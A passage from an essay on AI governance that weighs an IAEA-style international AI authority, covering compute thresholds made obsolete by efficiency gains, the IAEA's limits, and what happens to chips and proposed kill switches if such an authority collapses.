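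The technical limits could become obsolete while the organization stayed busy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer have to report it. If the requirement fell sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. The draft bans much of the research behind this progress, but a few people working on an alternative to today's methods would be hard to find. The director-general can tighten the limits for thirty days in an emergency, after which both governments have to agree. If they could not agree, the organization would still look healthy, because inspectors would go on visiting data centres and writing reports while the dangerous work moved to machines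 that nobody monitored.

The IAEA gives some support to both sides. Its first safeguards, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. They are now extensive, and 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the agency cannot compel governments, and that the most worrying states can decline its most intrusive inspections because the agreement that allows them is voluntary. Nuclear inspectors can measure physical material, but there is no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do.

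The collapse of an AI authority could be more dangerous than the collapse of most organizations, because the chips would remain. MIRI's draft lets members keep their chips for permitted uses, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, building it could take a decade or more, but the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also mention a less drastic option, in which the United States and China install kill switches in each other's clusters. If the authority then collapsed, each could disable the other's chips before a race began, though either might also be tempted to do so in a dispute unrelated to AI.
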